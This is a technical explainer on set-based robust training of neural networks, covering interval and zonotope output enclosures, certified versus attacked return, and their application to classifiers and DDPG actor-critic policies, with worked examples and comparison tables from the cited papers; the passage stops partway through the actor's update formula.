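# Training neural network policies on enclosed output sets: tighter worst-case bounds and their cost in ordinary performance

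## Policies, disturbed observations and output enclosures

Robust training with output enclosures is a group of methods for making neural networks provably less sensitive to small errors in their input. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights according to how good its output is for each individual input. Enclosure-based training starts from the whole set of inputs that a noisy sensor or an attacker could have produced, computes a region that is certain to contain every resulting output, and penalises large regions. No allowed disturbance can move the output outside this region, so a small region guarantees that the output changes little. However, a network whose output hardly reacts to its input may do its ordinary job less well.

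Many of these methods began with classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of several categories. Control is harder because a controller acts repeatedly, and a bad action changes the situation in which it must choose the next one.

### Policies, returns, actors and critics

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment in discrete steps. At step t the environment is in a state s (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles and velocities), the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It may give a single action or a probability for each possible action. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. If the new state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is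 a Markov decision process.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is a standard algorithm for learning such a policy with neural networks. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) designed it in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* for actions that are real numbers, such as the torque on a joint. Earlier deep Q-learning had to search for the highest-valued action at every step. Limiting each action to a few settings doesn't help much, because an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2187 actions. DDPG avoids this search by using two networks. The actor μ(s) outputs an action for state s, and the critic Q(s, a) estimates the long-run reward of taking action a in that state. The critic learns from recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′) by reducing the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)², where the target y = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)) is the reward just received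 plus the discounted value of what comes next. The actor learns from the critic through the chain rule. DDPG multiplies the gradient of Q with respect to a, at a = μ(s), by the gradient of μ(s) with respect to the actor's weights, which gives the change of weights that moves the action in the direction that raises its estimated value.

The critic's target contains the critic itself, so naive training tends to diverge. Lillicrap and colleagues compute the target from slowly moving copies of both networks, whose weights θ′ follow the trained weights θ by the rule θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′ with τ far below 1. Without these copies, learning was very poor in many of their environments. They also store transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples, because consecutive steps of an episode are too similar, and they add noise to the actions to make the agent explore. With one set of hyperparameters,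 the algorithm learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks. Its value estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on hard ones, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) still lists overestimated values and sensitivity to hyperparameters as its weaknesses. DDPG works only with points, since each sampled transition supplies one state, one action, one value and one gradient.

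### When the observation is wrong

A policy trained this way acts as if the state it receives is the true one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard model for when it is not. Its state-adversarial decision process extends the ordinary kind with a set B(s) of observations that may replace the true state s. An adversary ν is any function that picks an observation ν(s) from B(s). The policy acts on ν(s), while the environment transitions from s. For example, a car with a faulty position reading steers according to that reading, but its true position determines whether it hits a wall.

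In their experiments, B(s) is a box around the true state, so each coordinate of the observation may differ from the true coordinate by at most ε, the perturbation radius. For the simulated robots, they normalise the states first so that the same ε works for both angles and speeds. An older kind of robust reinforcement learning instead varies the environment (a heavier limb, a more slippery floor) and lets the agent observe the true state.

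For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues prove that the return under the strongest adversary is well defined and that repeated updates of a value function converge to it. Finding the best policy is more complicated. They build a three-state environment in which a policy that is optimal without disturbance earns nothing once the adversary swaps the observations, while choosing actions at random still earns something. They also show that a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process, and that sometimes no policy is best in every state. Robust training therefore has to compromise between states even when nothing is approximated. The usual goal is to solve a max-min problem by choosing the actor's weights to maximise the expected return that remains after the adversary has minimised it.

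### Certified, worst-case and attacked return

The inner minimum is the true worst-case return, and for a neural network policy it is rarely possible to compute. Researchers approach it from two sides. An attack is a procedure that searches for harmful observations inside the box, and the attacked return is what the policy earns against it. Since the attack is only one of the allowed adversaries, the true worst case can be lower but never higher. A certified return comes from a proof that covers all allowed adversaries together, and the proof may allow for outcomes that cannot occur, so the true worst case can be higher but never lower:

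certified return ≤ true worst-case return ≤ attacked return

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The state is a number that starts at 1, and the policy's action equals the observed state. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus noise that averages zero. The episode lasts two steps and ε is 0.5. Without disturbance the rewards are 2 and 4, a return of 6. An adversary that shifts the two observations by 0.1 and −0.4 lowers the return to 5.9, and another with shifts of −0.2 and −0.3 lowers it to 5.1, so testing only these two attacks would give a worst-case return of 5.1. Carrying whole intervals through the same two steps gives returns between 4 and 8, so the certified return is 4. This bound is exact, because two shifts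 of −0.5 produce rewards of 1.5 and 2.5.

Nominal return, the return without any disturbance, needs to be measured separately. It cannot be lower than the true worst case, because the adversary can leave the observation unchanged, but it can be higher or lower than the attacked return. For example, a simulated humanoid that Zhang and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common policy-learning algorithm, had an average return of 5271 without disturbance and 5648 under random noise.

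For the same reason, a failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful observation, not that the policy is robust. The ordinary PPO agent for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, had a nominal return of 4620. With ε = 0.05, its return was 4589 under an attack that followed the gradient of a critic, 4480 under random noise, and 4469 under an attack that looked for the largest change in the action. These results made the agent look almost immune. Zhang and colleagues then trained a new critic for the finished policy, with a penalty that kept the critic's values from changing sharply when the action changed slightly, and used it to steer the attack. The same policy's return fell to 914, which shows that the earlier attacks had searched poorly.

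A low certified return can mean that the policy is fragile or that the proof is loose. Telling which requires looking more closely at how the proofs work.

### Why the exact output set is out of reach

A certificate is based on the set of outputs that a network can give for a set of inputs. Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU is therefore in one of two modes, and once every mode is fixed, the whole network is a linear function that is easy to analyse. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes.

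*Reluplex* (Guy Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that postpones this splitting. It solves the linear part of the problem first and returns to the ReLUs only where necessary. A companion paper by the same group, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), reports that the solver could verify properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 ReLUs each, ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. For 300 ReLUs, the worst case is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. That exponential count describes one method and does not rule out a faster one, but both papers rely on a stronger result. Deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies a property written as linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for many problems that nobody knows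 how to solve quickly. An exact description of the output set would contain the answers to such questions, so computing it is NP-hard.

Computing the exact set of outputs a network can give under disturbed observations takes too long to do for every example in every training batch. Training therefore uses an enclosure, a computable set that contains all of these outputs and usually some that the network cannot give. The extra outputs, which come from the approximation, are the enclosure's conservatism. If a safety property holds for the whole enclosure, it holds for the network, but if it fails somewhere in the enclosure, the network may still satisfy it.

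### Intervals and zonotopes

The enclosure that requires the least computation is a box, which stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these bounds layer by layer. Each layer first applies an affine map, x ↦ Wx + b, with a weight matrix W and an offset b. If the incoming box has centre c and half-widths r, the outgoing box has centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on each pair of bounds separately. Because a box bounds each neuron separately, it loses any connection between neurons, such as two neurons always rising and falling together.

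A zonotope can represent how the values of different neurons depend on each other. It consists of a centre c and a generator matrix G, and contains all points c + Gβ with each entry of β between −1 and 1. Each column of G is a direction in which the set extends, and the corresponding entry of β determines how far the point moves in that direction. Two neurons that depend on the same entry of β stay linked. The box of radius ε around a state s is the zonotope with centre s and generator matrix εI, so each coordinate has its own entry of β. The bounds for each neuron are its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G.

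Singh, Gehr and colleagues showed in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* how to propagate zonotopes through networks with ReLU and S-shaped activation functions, and the set-based training methods build on that work. An affine map with weights W and bias b sends the zonotope with centre c and generators G exactly to the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generators WG.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a layer that rotates a two-dimensional set by 45 degrees. The set is a hexagon centred at the origin, with generators (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). After the rotation, it reaches from about −1.41 to 1.41 in each coordinate. Interval propagation has to start from the smallest box around the original hexagon, which is 4 wide and 2 high. Rotating that box gives bounds of about −2.12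 to 2.12, which are 50% wider even though the rotation is linear.

The ReLU is where zonotopes lose precision too, because the image of a zonotope under a bent function is generally not a zonotope. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, replace the bent function with a straight line plus an error term, one neuron at a time. The procedure first reads off the neuron's bounds l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes everything through; if u is at most 0, it outputs only zeros. In both cases the step is exact. If l lies below 0 and u above it, the line has the slope

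m = u / (u − l),

the slope of the chord between the two ends of the ReLU's graph on this interval. The difference ReLU(x) − mx is 0 at x = 0 and equals −lu / (u − l) at both x = l and x = u. It never leaves the range between those values, as Koller and colleagues prove, so three evaluations suffice to bound it. The enclosure then scales the neuron's row of G by m, shifts its centre up by half the maximum error, and adds a new generator of the same half-size that affects this neuron alone.

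The new generator makes the enclosure conservative because it lets the approximation error vary independently of x, whereas the true error is determined by x. For an interval of width w centred on zero, the new generator has size w/8, so halving the width halves the error. Once the interval no longer straddles zero, the error disappears. Errors in one layer also widen the sets that reach the next, where they cause more errors. Enclosures of ordinarily trained networks can therefore become very loose, since ordinary training takes no account of them, as Wendl and colleagues point out. Penalising the size of the enclosure during training discourages both a large set of real outputs and a large approximation error.

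### Two neurons that cancel

If a network feeds an input x between −1 and 1 to two identical neurons that each compute ReLU(x), and outputs their difference, its true output is always 0.

Interval propagation bounds each neuron between 0 and 1. It doesn't track that the neurons are equal, so it bounds their difference between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, which gives [−1, 1].

For the zonotope, l = −1 and u = 1 give a slope of 1/2 and an error between 0 and 1/2, so each neuron becomes x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. In the difference, the x/2 terms cancel because both neurons depend on the same x, and the offsets of 1/4 cancel too. The two error terms are actually equal, since both come from the same function of the same input, but the enclosure treats them as independent, so they do not cancel. This leaves ±1/4 ± 1/4, an output between −0.5 and 0.5. The true difference is always 0, so the entire width of this interval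 is conservatism.

Zonotopes are not always tighter. The same two neurons show this if the network outputs their sum:

| Quantity | True range | Intervals | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Sum | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 2 |

The straight line with its error band includes negative values, which a ReLU never outputs, and nothing cancels in the sum to compensate. Zonotopes gain their advantage from dependencies between neurons, which are common in deep networks. The enclosures are also off-centre: at the undisturbed input x = 0, each neuron outputs 0, but the centre of its enclosure is 1/4. A training method that measures accuracy at the centre of an output zonotope is therefore not measuring the accuracy of the network's ordinary output, although the centre approaches that output as the set shrinks.

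Splitting the input interval at 0 would remove the error. On [−1, 0] both neurons output 0, on [0, 1] both output x, and the difference is 0 in each half. Verification tools routinely split the inputs of trained networks this way, but in the worst case they must check the exponential number of cases described above, so a network that needs no splitting takes far less computation to verify.

The methods differ in how they compute the gradient from the network's outputs. Adversarial training uses an attack to find one bad observation in the box and updates the weights along the gradient of the network's output for it, without computing an enclosure. IBP training computes output bounds and takes one gradient at the worst point within them. For the two cancelling neurons, that point would be 1 or −1, values that no input can produce. Replacing the intervals with zonotopes tightens the bound,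 but training that uses only the worst point still takes one gradient and ignores the rest of the enclosure. Koller and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the zonotope's centre and generators, which yields a gradient for the whole set, with a separate direction for each point in it.

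## Training a classifier with a set of gradients

Koller and colleagues introduced the gradient set for classifiers. In each training iteration, for an image x with correct label t, the program computes a zonotope that encloses the outputs for all images within ε of x. It then computes a loss from this zonotope, backpropagates the gradient of the loss through the layers, and updates the weights. Point-based training follows the same steps with a single output vector instead of a zonotope.

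### A loss for a whole output set

A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. For an output zonotope Y with centre c, generator matrix G and n classes, the loss is

loss = (1 − τ) · L(t, c) + (τ/ε) · ‖Y‖_F

L is a standard loss at the centre, here cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. ‖Y‖_F is the F-radius, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of G, divided by n. τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the size of the output set gets relative to accuracy. Dividing by ε makes the penalty measure how strongly the network magnifies the disturbance, which makes τ easier to tune.

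The F-radius is a rough substitute for the zonotope's volume, which takes too long to compute. If a single output has 100 generators of size 0.01, the set reaches a distance of 1 from its centre, but its F-radius is only 0.1. A small F-radius is therefore not a certificate, and the bounds of the enclosure still have to be verified after training.

The gradient of this loss has two parts. For the centre it is c′ = (1 − τ)∇L(t, c), as in ordinary training apart from the factor. For the generators it is

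G′ = (τ/ε) · G / (n‖G‖)

where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Together, c′ and G′ form another zonotope, the gradient set. The output c + Gβ has the gradient c′ + G′β. Because G′ is a positive multiple of G, the part G′β points in the same direction as Gβ, which is the displacement of this output from the centre. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the penalty pulls every output straight towards the centre, and pulls harder on outputs that lie farther away. The accuracy part moves the whole set together.

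An earlier version of the method, in Koller, Ladner and Althoff's *End-To-End Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, penalised the sum of the absolute values in G instead of the F-radius. The gradient of that sum contains only the signs of the entries, so for a set with the single generator (2, 1), it would move the end point at (2, 1) along the diagonal (1, 1), which misses the centre. Penalising the F-radius moves the end point straight towards the centre.

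### Carrying the gradient set back

At a linear layer with weight matrix W, the program multiplies c′ and G′ by the transpose Wᵀ. Activation functions take more work. The enclosure replaces each one with a line of slope m and an error between e₁ and e₂, and all three numbers depend on the neuron's bounds, which depend in turn on the incoming centre and generators. A change in an early weight therefore changes the output set in two ways, by moving the set that the line maps and by changing the line and its error band. For one neuron with incoming centre c and generator row G, the gradient is

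m · (c′, G′) + (c′c + G′Gᵀ) · ∇m + ½(c′ + g′) · ∇e₂ + ½(c′ − g′) · ∇e₁

Here c′ and G′ are the gradients from the next layer for the neuron's centre and its existing generators, and g′ is the gradient for the new generator that represents the approximation error. The product rule gives the term with ∇m. The last two terms let training reduce the approximation error.

For a ReLU whose input interval has centre c and half-width r and straddles zero, the slope is 1/2 + c/(2r) and the new generator has size (r² − c²)/(4r). With c = 0.5 and r = 1, the slope is 0.75 and the new generator is 0.1875, so the enclosed output extends 0.9375 to either side of its centre. Lowering c to 0 increases the new generator to 0.25 but reduces the slope to 0.5, so the output extends only 0.75. At c = −0.5 it extends about 0.44, and at c = −1 the neuron is off and its output has no spread. A penalty on this neuron's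 spread therefore tends to switch it off. That makes the enclosure exact, but a neuron that is always off contributes nothing to the classification.

The weight update combines the gradient set at a layer's output with the input set of the same layer. If the input set has centre c and generators G, the gradient for the weight matrix is

c′cᵀ + G′Gᵀ

and the gradient for the bias is c′ alone, since a bias moves the set without resizing it. The term c′cᵀ is the update of point-based training. G′Gᵀ adds the contribution of the spread. One can read the sum as an average. If each entry of β is −1 or 1 with equal probability, c′cᵀ + G′Gᵀ is the expected product of an output's gradient and the corresponding input.

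The set of gradients is thus reduced to one ordinary weight update. This update is the exact derivative of the loss, which is a single number, so automatic differentiation would give the same matrices. The update in the earlier version was only approximate. Koller and colleagues carried gradients back through the slopes alone, leaving out the terms with ∇m and the errors. They also averaged over entries of β spread evenly between −1 and 1, which reduces the weight of G′Gᵀ to a third.

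### One weight

The smallest possible network shows what the penalty costs. Let y = wx, where x is 1 ± 0.1, the target is 2, L is half the squared error, and τ = 0.1. The output set has centre w and one generator, 0.1w. Its F-radius is 0.1|w|, and dividing by ε = 0.1 leaves a penalty of τ|w|:

loss = 0.9 · ½(w − 2)² + 0.1|w|

Without the penalty, the best weight is 2, which gives the correct output at x = 1 and an output set from 1.8 to 2.2. At this weight c′ is 0 and G′ is 1, so the gradient is 1 at the upper end of the set, −1 at the lower end and 0 in the middle. The gradient for the weight is c′ · 1 + G′ · 0.1 = 0.1. With a step size of 1, w moves from 2 to 1.9, then to 1.89 and 1.889, and converges to the solution of 0.9(w − 2) + 0.1 = 0, which is w = 2 − 1/9 ≈ 1.889.

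The output radius has fallen from 0.2 to 0.189, and the nominal output now misses the target by 0.111. This error arises because training has made the network less sensitive to an input on which its answer depends. None of it comes from conservatism, since the network is linear and the enclosure contains only outputs that the network can produce. If the network had a bias, training could set w to 0 and the output would always be 2, with no error and no spread. With many training examples and different targets, a constant output would be wrong for most of them, and the conflict between accuracy and a small radius would return.

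The smaller set has a larger worst-case error. It runs from 1.7 to 2.078, so its worst output misses the target by 0.3, compared with 0.2 before. For a task with numerical targets, shrinking the output set and lowering the worst-case loss are different aims, and here they conflict. In classification, such a miss does no harm as long as the correct class keeps the largest output across the whole set. A strong enough penalty can also reduce the best weight, 2 − τ/(1 − τ), to 0, which happens at τ = 2/3.

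### The boundary loss of TRADES

Combining an accuracy term with a robustness term goes back to TRADES, a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019). That team is not the one that defined the state-adversarial decision process. The paper splits a classifier's robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without disturbance. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where a small disturbance could change the answer.

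In their example, which uses no neural network, the trade-off comes from the task itself, as it did with the single weight. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an adversary can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time whatever the adversary does, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

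For an image x with label t and network outputs f(x), the TRADES loss is

L(t, f(x)) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x. The second term, the boundary loss, compares the network's output for the disturbed image with its output for the original, so it needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it as the largest KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of class probabilities lies from another. Training finds the disturbed image with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small steps uphill on the loss and returns to the box whenever it leaves it. The search starts at a slightly shifted copy of x, because at x itself the two outputs are equal and the gradient is zero.

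Raising 1/λ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on undisturbed images. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, accuracy under attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clean accuracy barely changed (99.41% to 99.16%), probably because the task is easier. TRADES doesn't compute an enclosure, so conservatism can't explain the loss on CIFAR-10 either.

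Koller and colleagues describe their loss as a generalisation of the TRADES loss. The two have the same structure, but no value of τ turns the F-radius into the boundary loss. The boundary loss depends only on the farthest output that the attack found, so it gives no gradient for shrinking the set in other directions, while the F-radius accounts for all directions. In the single-weight example the difference almost disappears, because a set on a line has only one direction. With half the squared error in both terms and 1/λ = 6, the TRADES loss has its minimum at w ≈ 1.887, close to the set-based loss's minimum at 1.889. However, the TRADES loss does not penalise a large approximation error, so a network can resist every attack and still have an enclosure too loose to prove that it is robust.

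### Accuracy, attacks and proofs on four image collections

To compare the methods, Koller and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and TinyImageNet (larger images in 200 classes). They reimplemented TRADES, IBP and SABR, which is similar to IBP but propagates a smaller box placed by an attack. They averaged the results of the best three of five runs, which hides failed runs.

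The measure of verification is unusually strict. An image counts as "fast-verified" if one zonotope pass through the network, with no splitting into cases, proves that the correct class has the largest output throughout the box. Checking the 10,000 MNIST test images this way takes about 30 minutes. Other work usually reports what slower tools can prove by splitting into cases, which can take up to 34 hours for MNIST networks.

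The "falsified accuracy" column in their results also has a misleading name. They define it as the percentage of images for which PGD finds a misclassified disturbance. On MNIST it is 97.52% for the set-trained network, and the fast-verified share is 95.89%. Under that definition the two could not add up to more than 100%, because no image can belong to both groups. The column must therefore show the accuracy that remains under attack, which is how Koller and colleagues defined the corresponding measure in the earlier version.

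| Images (ε) | Training | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Fast-verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1) | TRADES | 99.40 | 98.40 | 0.00 |
| | IBP | 97.76 | 96.32 | 95.58 |
| | SABR | 97.94 | 95.84 | 92.80 |
| | Set-based | 98.76 | 97.52 | 95.89 |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255) | TRADES | 82.96 | 67.35 | 0.00 |
| | IBP | 46.54 | 42.13 | 36.83 |
| | SABR | 54.20 | 48.04 | 39.96 |
| | Set-based | 63.87 | 55.17 | 37.79 |
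| SVHN (0.01) | TRADES | 91.30 | 78.34 | 0.00 |
| | IBP | 72.33 | 61.27 | 46.93 |
| | SABR | 81.79 | 63.26 | 12.62 |
| | Set-based | 82.66 | 72.35 | 39.60 |
| TinyImageNet (1/255) | TRADES | 28.14 | 19.80 | 0.00 |
| | IBP | 9.62 | 8.76 | 2.89 |
| | SABR | 13.74 | 12.49 | 3.68 |
| | Set-based | 16.70 | 14.80 | 0.02 |

On all four datasets, set-based training has higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than IBP and SABR. It has the highest verified accuracy only on MNIST, where it beats IBP by 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs. SABR leads on CIFAR-10 and IBP on SVHN. On TinyImageNet, a single pass can verify almost none of the set-trained networks' predictions.

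Set-based training has lower clean accuracy than TRADES, by 0.6 points on MNIST and 19 points on CIFAR-10. TRADES also has the highest accuracy under attack throughout. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) later warned of overestimates for this method in particular. Still, the TRADES networks are not necessarily fragile because they have 0% fast-verified accuracy. When Koller and colleagues searched for the largest radius at which each MNIST image could be verified, the TRADES network averaged 0.07, so one pass can prove some robustness at radii below the 0.1 used in the table.

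For the set-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack exceeds the verified share by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 for IBP. A slower verifier could prove or disprove robustness for many of the images in this gap, which might change the ranking. SABR in particular relies on verification with splitting, and Koller and colleagues interpret its weak result on SVHN as a sign that its networks need a stronger verifier.

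### How much the size penalty contributes

Koller and colleagues varied τ on a smaller, three-layer network. Clean accuracy falls at every step, while the verified share rises to a peak and then drops:

| τ | MNIST clean (%) | MNIST verified (%) | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.87 | 89.40 | 61.42 | 31.98 |
| 0.01 | 98.74 | 93.45 | 59.29 | 39.59 |
| 0.1 | 97.57 | 94.03 | 54.90 | 41.57 |
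| 0.2 | 97.17 | 93.70 | 50.53 | 40.08 |
| 0.3 | 96.59 | 88.91 | 45.55 | 36.13 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty τ from 0 to 0.01 adds 7.6 points of verified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Raising it further to 0.1 adds only 2.0 points of verified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4. Verified accuracy then drops at τ = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, only 41.29% of the images are still classified correctly under attack at this setting, so verified accuracy could not exceed that even with a perfect verifier. On MNIST, the drop comes mainly from unstable training, as the best run still reached 93.95%.

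The peak also affects the comparison with SABR. For the six-layer network on CIFAR-10, Koller and colleagues chose τ = 0.005, which favours clean accuracy. A larger τ might have closed the two-point gap in verified accuracy but given up part of the lead in clean accuracy.

The 89.40% at τ = 0 is more puzzling, because the loss there contains no size penalty. The input sets probably explain part of it. To save computation, Koller and colleagues sometimes built the input set from attacks instead of propagating the full box. They ran several attacks on each image, centred the set on the average attacked image, and used the scaled attack directions as generators. With a single attack δ, this set is the line segment from x to x + 2δ, centred on the attacked image x + δ. The MNIST results for τ = 0.1 are identical to those they report elsewhere for attack-built sets, so the whole τ comparison apparently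 used such sets. If so, the accuracy term alone already amounts to adversarial training.

Adversarial training is unlikely to fully explain this, because the TRADES networks were also trained on attacked images and had no verified answers, although they were larger. The accuracy term also has an effect, because it measures the loss at the centre of the enclosure, which approximation errors shift. Large errors can therefore reduce accuracy at the centre, and the gradient passes back to these errors through the slope and error terms even when τ is 0. Training with τ = 0 on the full box would separate the two effects, but Koller and colleagues report results for the full box only at τ = 0.1, where using it made almost no difference (93.83% verified, against 94.03%).

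The type of enclosure had a fairly small effect on MNIST. Set-based training reached 95.35% verified and 97.77% clean accuracy with intervals, compared with 96.13% and 98.60% with zonotopes and the new enclosure. Zonotopes with the older enclosure of Singh and colleagues reached 94.44% verified accuracy, mostly because of weak runs. The best run with the older enclosure reached 96.04%, close to the new enclosure's best of 96.25%. Koller and colleagues attribute the difference to the new enclosure's smaller approximation errors. However, their proof that these errors are never larger than the older enclosure's covers S-shaped activation functions, and these networks use ReLUs.

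### What conservatism cost in the earlier version

The earlier experiments come closer to separating the performance lost to conservatism from the performance lost to robustness itself. Koller and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with ε = 0.1, once including the approximation errors in the propagated sets and once leaving them out. Sets that leave out these errors can miss real outputs, so they are no longer enclosures.

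| Hidden layers | Clean, with errors (%) | Clean, without errors (%) | Verified, with errors (%) | Verified, without errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 neurons | 72.24 | 90.54 | 19.14 | 2.36 |
| 5 × 100 neurons | 41.78 | 90.52 | 9.42 | 0.68 |
| 7 × 250 neurons | 33.66 | 89.52 | 6.18 | 0.02 |

Leaving out the approximation errors raised clean accuracy by 18 points in the smallest network and by 56 in the largest, where errors build up over more layers. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from outputs the networks could not produce, which distorted the gradients. Networks trained on PGD attacks reached 97% to 98%, still 7 to 9 points higher than networks trained on sets without the errors. However, the verified share fell almost to zero without the errors, because training can only reduce approximation errors that appear in its loss.

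The problem was small at a tenth of this radius (ε = 0.01). The largest network had 96.56% clean accuracy, and 95.18% of its answers were verified. A PGD-trained network of the same size had 98.16% clean accuracy, but only 4.36% of its answers were verified. The later version reached 98.76% clean accuracy at ε = 0.1, but Koller and colleagues had changed the penalty, the backward pass, the input sets and the type of network, so the result cannot be attributed to any one change.

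### Output size and computing time

The penalty shrinks the output sets. Koller and colleagues compared the best MNIST networks by the interval norm, which adds up the edge lengths of the smallest box around each output set. Over the first 1000 test images, the norm averaged 276 for TRADES, 5.26 for SABR, 4.77 for IBP and 1.85 for set-based training.

Small output sets alone do not make a classifier more robust. Halving the weights and biases of the last layer would halve every output set, but it would also halve the differences between the class scores, so every prediction and proof would stay the same. The cross-entropy term discourages this rescaling but does not rule it out. In the search for the largest verifiable radius, the set-trained network averaged 0.178, about the same as SABR (0.179) and slightly below IBP (0.186), although its output sets were less than half as large as theirs.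 Compared with TRADES, however, its output sets were about 150 times smaller and its verifiable radius was two and a half times larger.

A pass through κ layers with at most n neurons each takes on the order of n²κ operations in point-based training and n²qκ in set-based training, where q is the number of generators in the zonotope. The full input box needs one generator per input value, so q starts at 3072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and every activation layer adds one per neuron. To keep q small, Koller and colleagues used the attack-built input sets, which need only a few generators, and carried the approximation errors through the network as intervals that they added to the zonotope at the end. An epoch on MNIST (one pass through the training images) then took 61.2 seconds, compared with 6.1 for point-based training, 19.9 for IBP, 49.6 for TRADES and 52.0 for SABR.

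## Set-based training of an actor and a critic

The accuracy part of a classifier's loss can compare the centre of the output set with a known label, but an actor has no labels. Wendl and colleagues therefore built the size penalty into DDPG, where the critic's gradient determines how each action should change. Their 2024 preprint describes the algorithm, and the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 uses the same losses.

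The algorithm has two variants. SA-PC (set-based actor, point-based critic) penalises the size of the set of actions and trains the critic in the ordinary way. SA-SC (set-based actor, set-based critic) also computes sets of values and penalises their size.

### One step of training

At each step, the program builds the box of radius ε around the current state s and propagates it through the actor to get an action zonotope with centre c_A and generators G_A. Exploration noise shifts this set without resizing it. The environment accepts only one action, so the agent executes the shifted centre and receives a reward r and a new state s′. SA-SC stores the whole action set in the replay buffer with s, r and s′, while SA-PC needs only the centre.

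The program then draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer. For each transition, SA-SC combines the box of states with the action set and propagates the product through the critic, which gives an interval of values with centre c_Q and generators G_Q. The target y is a single number, computed as in DDPG without accounting for disturbances. The program updates the critic first and then the actor.

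For example, take a linear actor a = 0.5s and a linear critic Q = 6a − s, and let the state be s = 1 with ε = 0.1. The actions then range from 0.45 to 0.55. Noise of 0.02 shifts this range to between 0.47 and 0.57, and the agent executes 0.52. The centre of the value set is 6 · 0.52 − 1 = 2.12. The action contributes a generator of 6 · 0.05 = 0.3 and the state one of −0.1, so G_Q = [0.3, −0.1] and the values range from 1.72 to 2.52.

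This interval is wider than an error in the observation alone would make it. If the true state is 1 and only the observation varies, the critic's state input stays at 1 and the value changes by at most 0.3 in either direction. The product of the two sets pairs every state in the box with every action, which raises this bound to 0.4. Only the critic, not the actor, can remove the part that comes from the state, by responding less to its state input.

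### The two updates

The critic's loss for one transition is

½(c_Q − y)² + (η_Q/ε) · ln(diameter of the value set)

The diameter is the distance between the ends of the interval, which equals twice the sum of the absolute values of the entries in G_Q. The first term moves the centre towards the target, and the second narrows the interval. Unlike in the classifier's loss, a larger size penalty does not reduce the weight of the accuracy term, and η_Q can be any positive number.

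For a target of y = 2, the example has an error of 0.12 at the centre. With the published settings, η_Q = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the penalty has weight 0.1 and its gradient with respect to G_Q is [0.25, −0.25]. Multiplying this gradient by the generators of the critic's inputs gives the penalty's contribution to the weight updates, which is 0.25 · 0.05 = 0.0125 for the critic's action weight (6) and −0.25 · 0.1 = −0.025 for its state weight (−1). Gradient descent subtracts these numbers, so both weights move towards 0 and the critic becomes flatter.

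The actor's update is also a zonotope, and its weights follow it upwards instead of downwards. The centre is the ordinary policy gradient of DDPG. The generator part is

−(η_μ/ε) · [ω · ∇ ln(diameter of the action set) + (1 − ω) · ∇ ln(diameter of the value set)]

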